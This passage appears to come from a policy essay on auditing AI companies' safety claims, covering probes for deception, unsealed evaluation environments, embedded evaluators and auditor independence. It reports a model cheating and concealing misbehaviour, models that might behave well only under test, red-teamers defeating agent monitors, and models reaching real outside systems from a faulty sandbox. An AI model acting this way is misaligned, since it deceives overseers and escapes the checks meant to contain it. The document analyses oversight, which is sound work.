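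Another reply is that tests can provide evidence without proof. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective. A clean test result lowers that chance to about 2.6% if such a model would give itself away half the time, but leaves it at 5% if the model would always behave well when tested. Seth and Sankarapu are right that a clean result doesn't show how often the test would catch such a model, and that rate may fall as models get better at recognising tests.

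GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and hid misbehaviour in fairly overt ways, and OpenAI noticed and reported this. METR took it as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also have detected something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. But METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. It thought that tests before release could never settle this question, and that outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so.

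Seth and Sankarapu want examiners to look inside the model as well. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical test for patterns in a model's internal activity, such as those that accompany lying. They cite experiments in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At that rate, 100,000 honest responses would produce 1,000 false alarms. The researchers who ran the experiments also knew which responses were deceptive, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown objective would not. Seth and Sankarapu think these methods are too immature to close the gap alone. They propose limiting how much weight the law gives to behavioural tests and trying the new methods in voluntary audits first.

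### Test environments that were not sealed

An attestation can also be false because of a mistake nobody has noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had misconfigured some of its cybersecurity evaluations. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the test environments were supposed to be sealed off, but Claude models reached the open internet and got into the real systems of outside organisations. METR has been investigating.

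A manager could have read the design documents, asked the engineers and certified in good faith that one of these tests took place "in an isolated environment", and the statement would still have been false. Whether she would be liable in California depends partly on whether her belief was reasonable. Most of the evidence described above would not have helped the auditor detect the error. The transcripts would have been genuine and the model's hash would have matched. A re-run in the same environment would have repeated the mistake, and someone reading the transcripts might have thought a real organisation's server was part of the simulation.

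The auditor would have to check that the test environment was sealed, for instance by trying to reach an outside address from inside it before the evaluation began. The auditor could then use the company's network records to check whether anything left it during the evaluation. Neither check requires expertise in AI, and both are much cheaper than repeating an evaluation.

A fault like this also casts doubt on the result, because a model with internet access may be able to look up answers. And it can make many attestations false at once. If 30 of a developer's 40 evaluations use the same faulty environment, an auditor who picks one at random has a 75% chance of picking an affected test. The auditor will notice the fault only if they check the test conditions as well as the score.

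### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company, could watch a test happen instead of reconstructing it afterwards. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged that their companies would bring in such evaluators. Altman described their access as "employee-like". Anthropic said its evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models.

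Earlier visits suggest this could be valuable. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Both companies presumably wanted their monitoring to work and had far more people who understood it, so the visitors found problems that insiders had missed.

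#### Anthropic's first choice

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. It pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty's findings could be honest, but Anthropic chose and pays its own auditor, as companies did under Gujarat's old audit system, and the auditor has a second commercial relationship to protect. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would fund their own work.

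#### Who decides what to publish

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

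Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. That disclosure is useful because readers who know that something important is missing can at least give the report less weight.

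#### OpenAI's pilot

On 16 November OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for choosing the scope, working on site, settling disputes, talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work:

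- Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings.
- METR will assess alignment (whether the model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error.
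- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment evaluations OpenAI runs late in a model's development.

None of the four projects, as described, is designed to verify that OpenAI completed the evaluations it reports. Transluce's project comes closest, because it could show that an evaluation was too weak and might incidentally reveal that one never happened.

The access is also narrower than Altman's phrase suggested. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee would therefore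 have to report a skipped test with OpenAI's knowledge. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for letting them in voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem fair. The assessors can see model versions, source code and training data that no outsider could have demanded. Most of what they lack is the informal information that would show them where to look.

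### Secrecy, security, cost and staff

Companies have good reason to keep some of this information secret, because a rival could copy a training method from a careless report. But readers may need the same details to judge the risk. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR published them. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

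Verifying an attestation should cause less conflict than producing a general report on risk. An auditor could publish which of the six claims it had confirmed and what kind of evidence it had used, without revealing how the company trains its models, and give the full version to the regulator. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company could stop an auditor from checking a false claim by calling the evidence confidential.

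Auditors can also be a security risk. In August 2026, METR disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information, but an auditor that stored unreleased models from several companies would be a very attractive target.

Having auditors work on the company's premises reduces that risk but makes it easier for the company to watch them. The companies have discussed having employees observe embedded teams at work. An employee who sees which evaluations the auditor selects could warn colleagues to tidy up the records. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that also stop the company from observing or influencing the tests.

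A $1 million AAL-2 audit would be a modest expense for the companies involved, much less than the $15.3 million that a four-week delay cost the hypothetical developer in the earlier example. Money can still compromise an auditor. METR avoids this by taking no payment for its assessments, although *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies give it free access and tokens. METR also raised about $71 million in donor commitments in six months, which few other auditors could expect to match.

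An auditor who refuses payment is still not fully independent, because the company can refuse access next time. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood stood by the findings in their report on Hugging Face, but told readers that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident had influenced how they wrote, edited and redacted it. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure.

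A few organisations already do much of the work of auditing AI companies. Between 20 October and 5 November 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's risk report and published the results of its own tests at OpenAI. It was also due to start work as one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. The companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one of them from working at another at the same time. If that rule applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the other company would have to find a less experienced replacement. A rule that applied only to individual staff would protect trade secrets nearly as well and would leave more experienced evaluators available.
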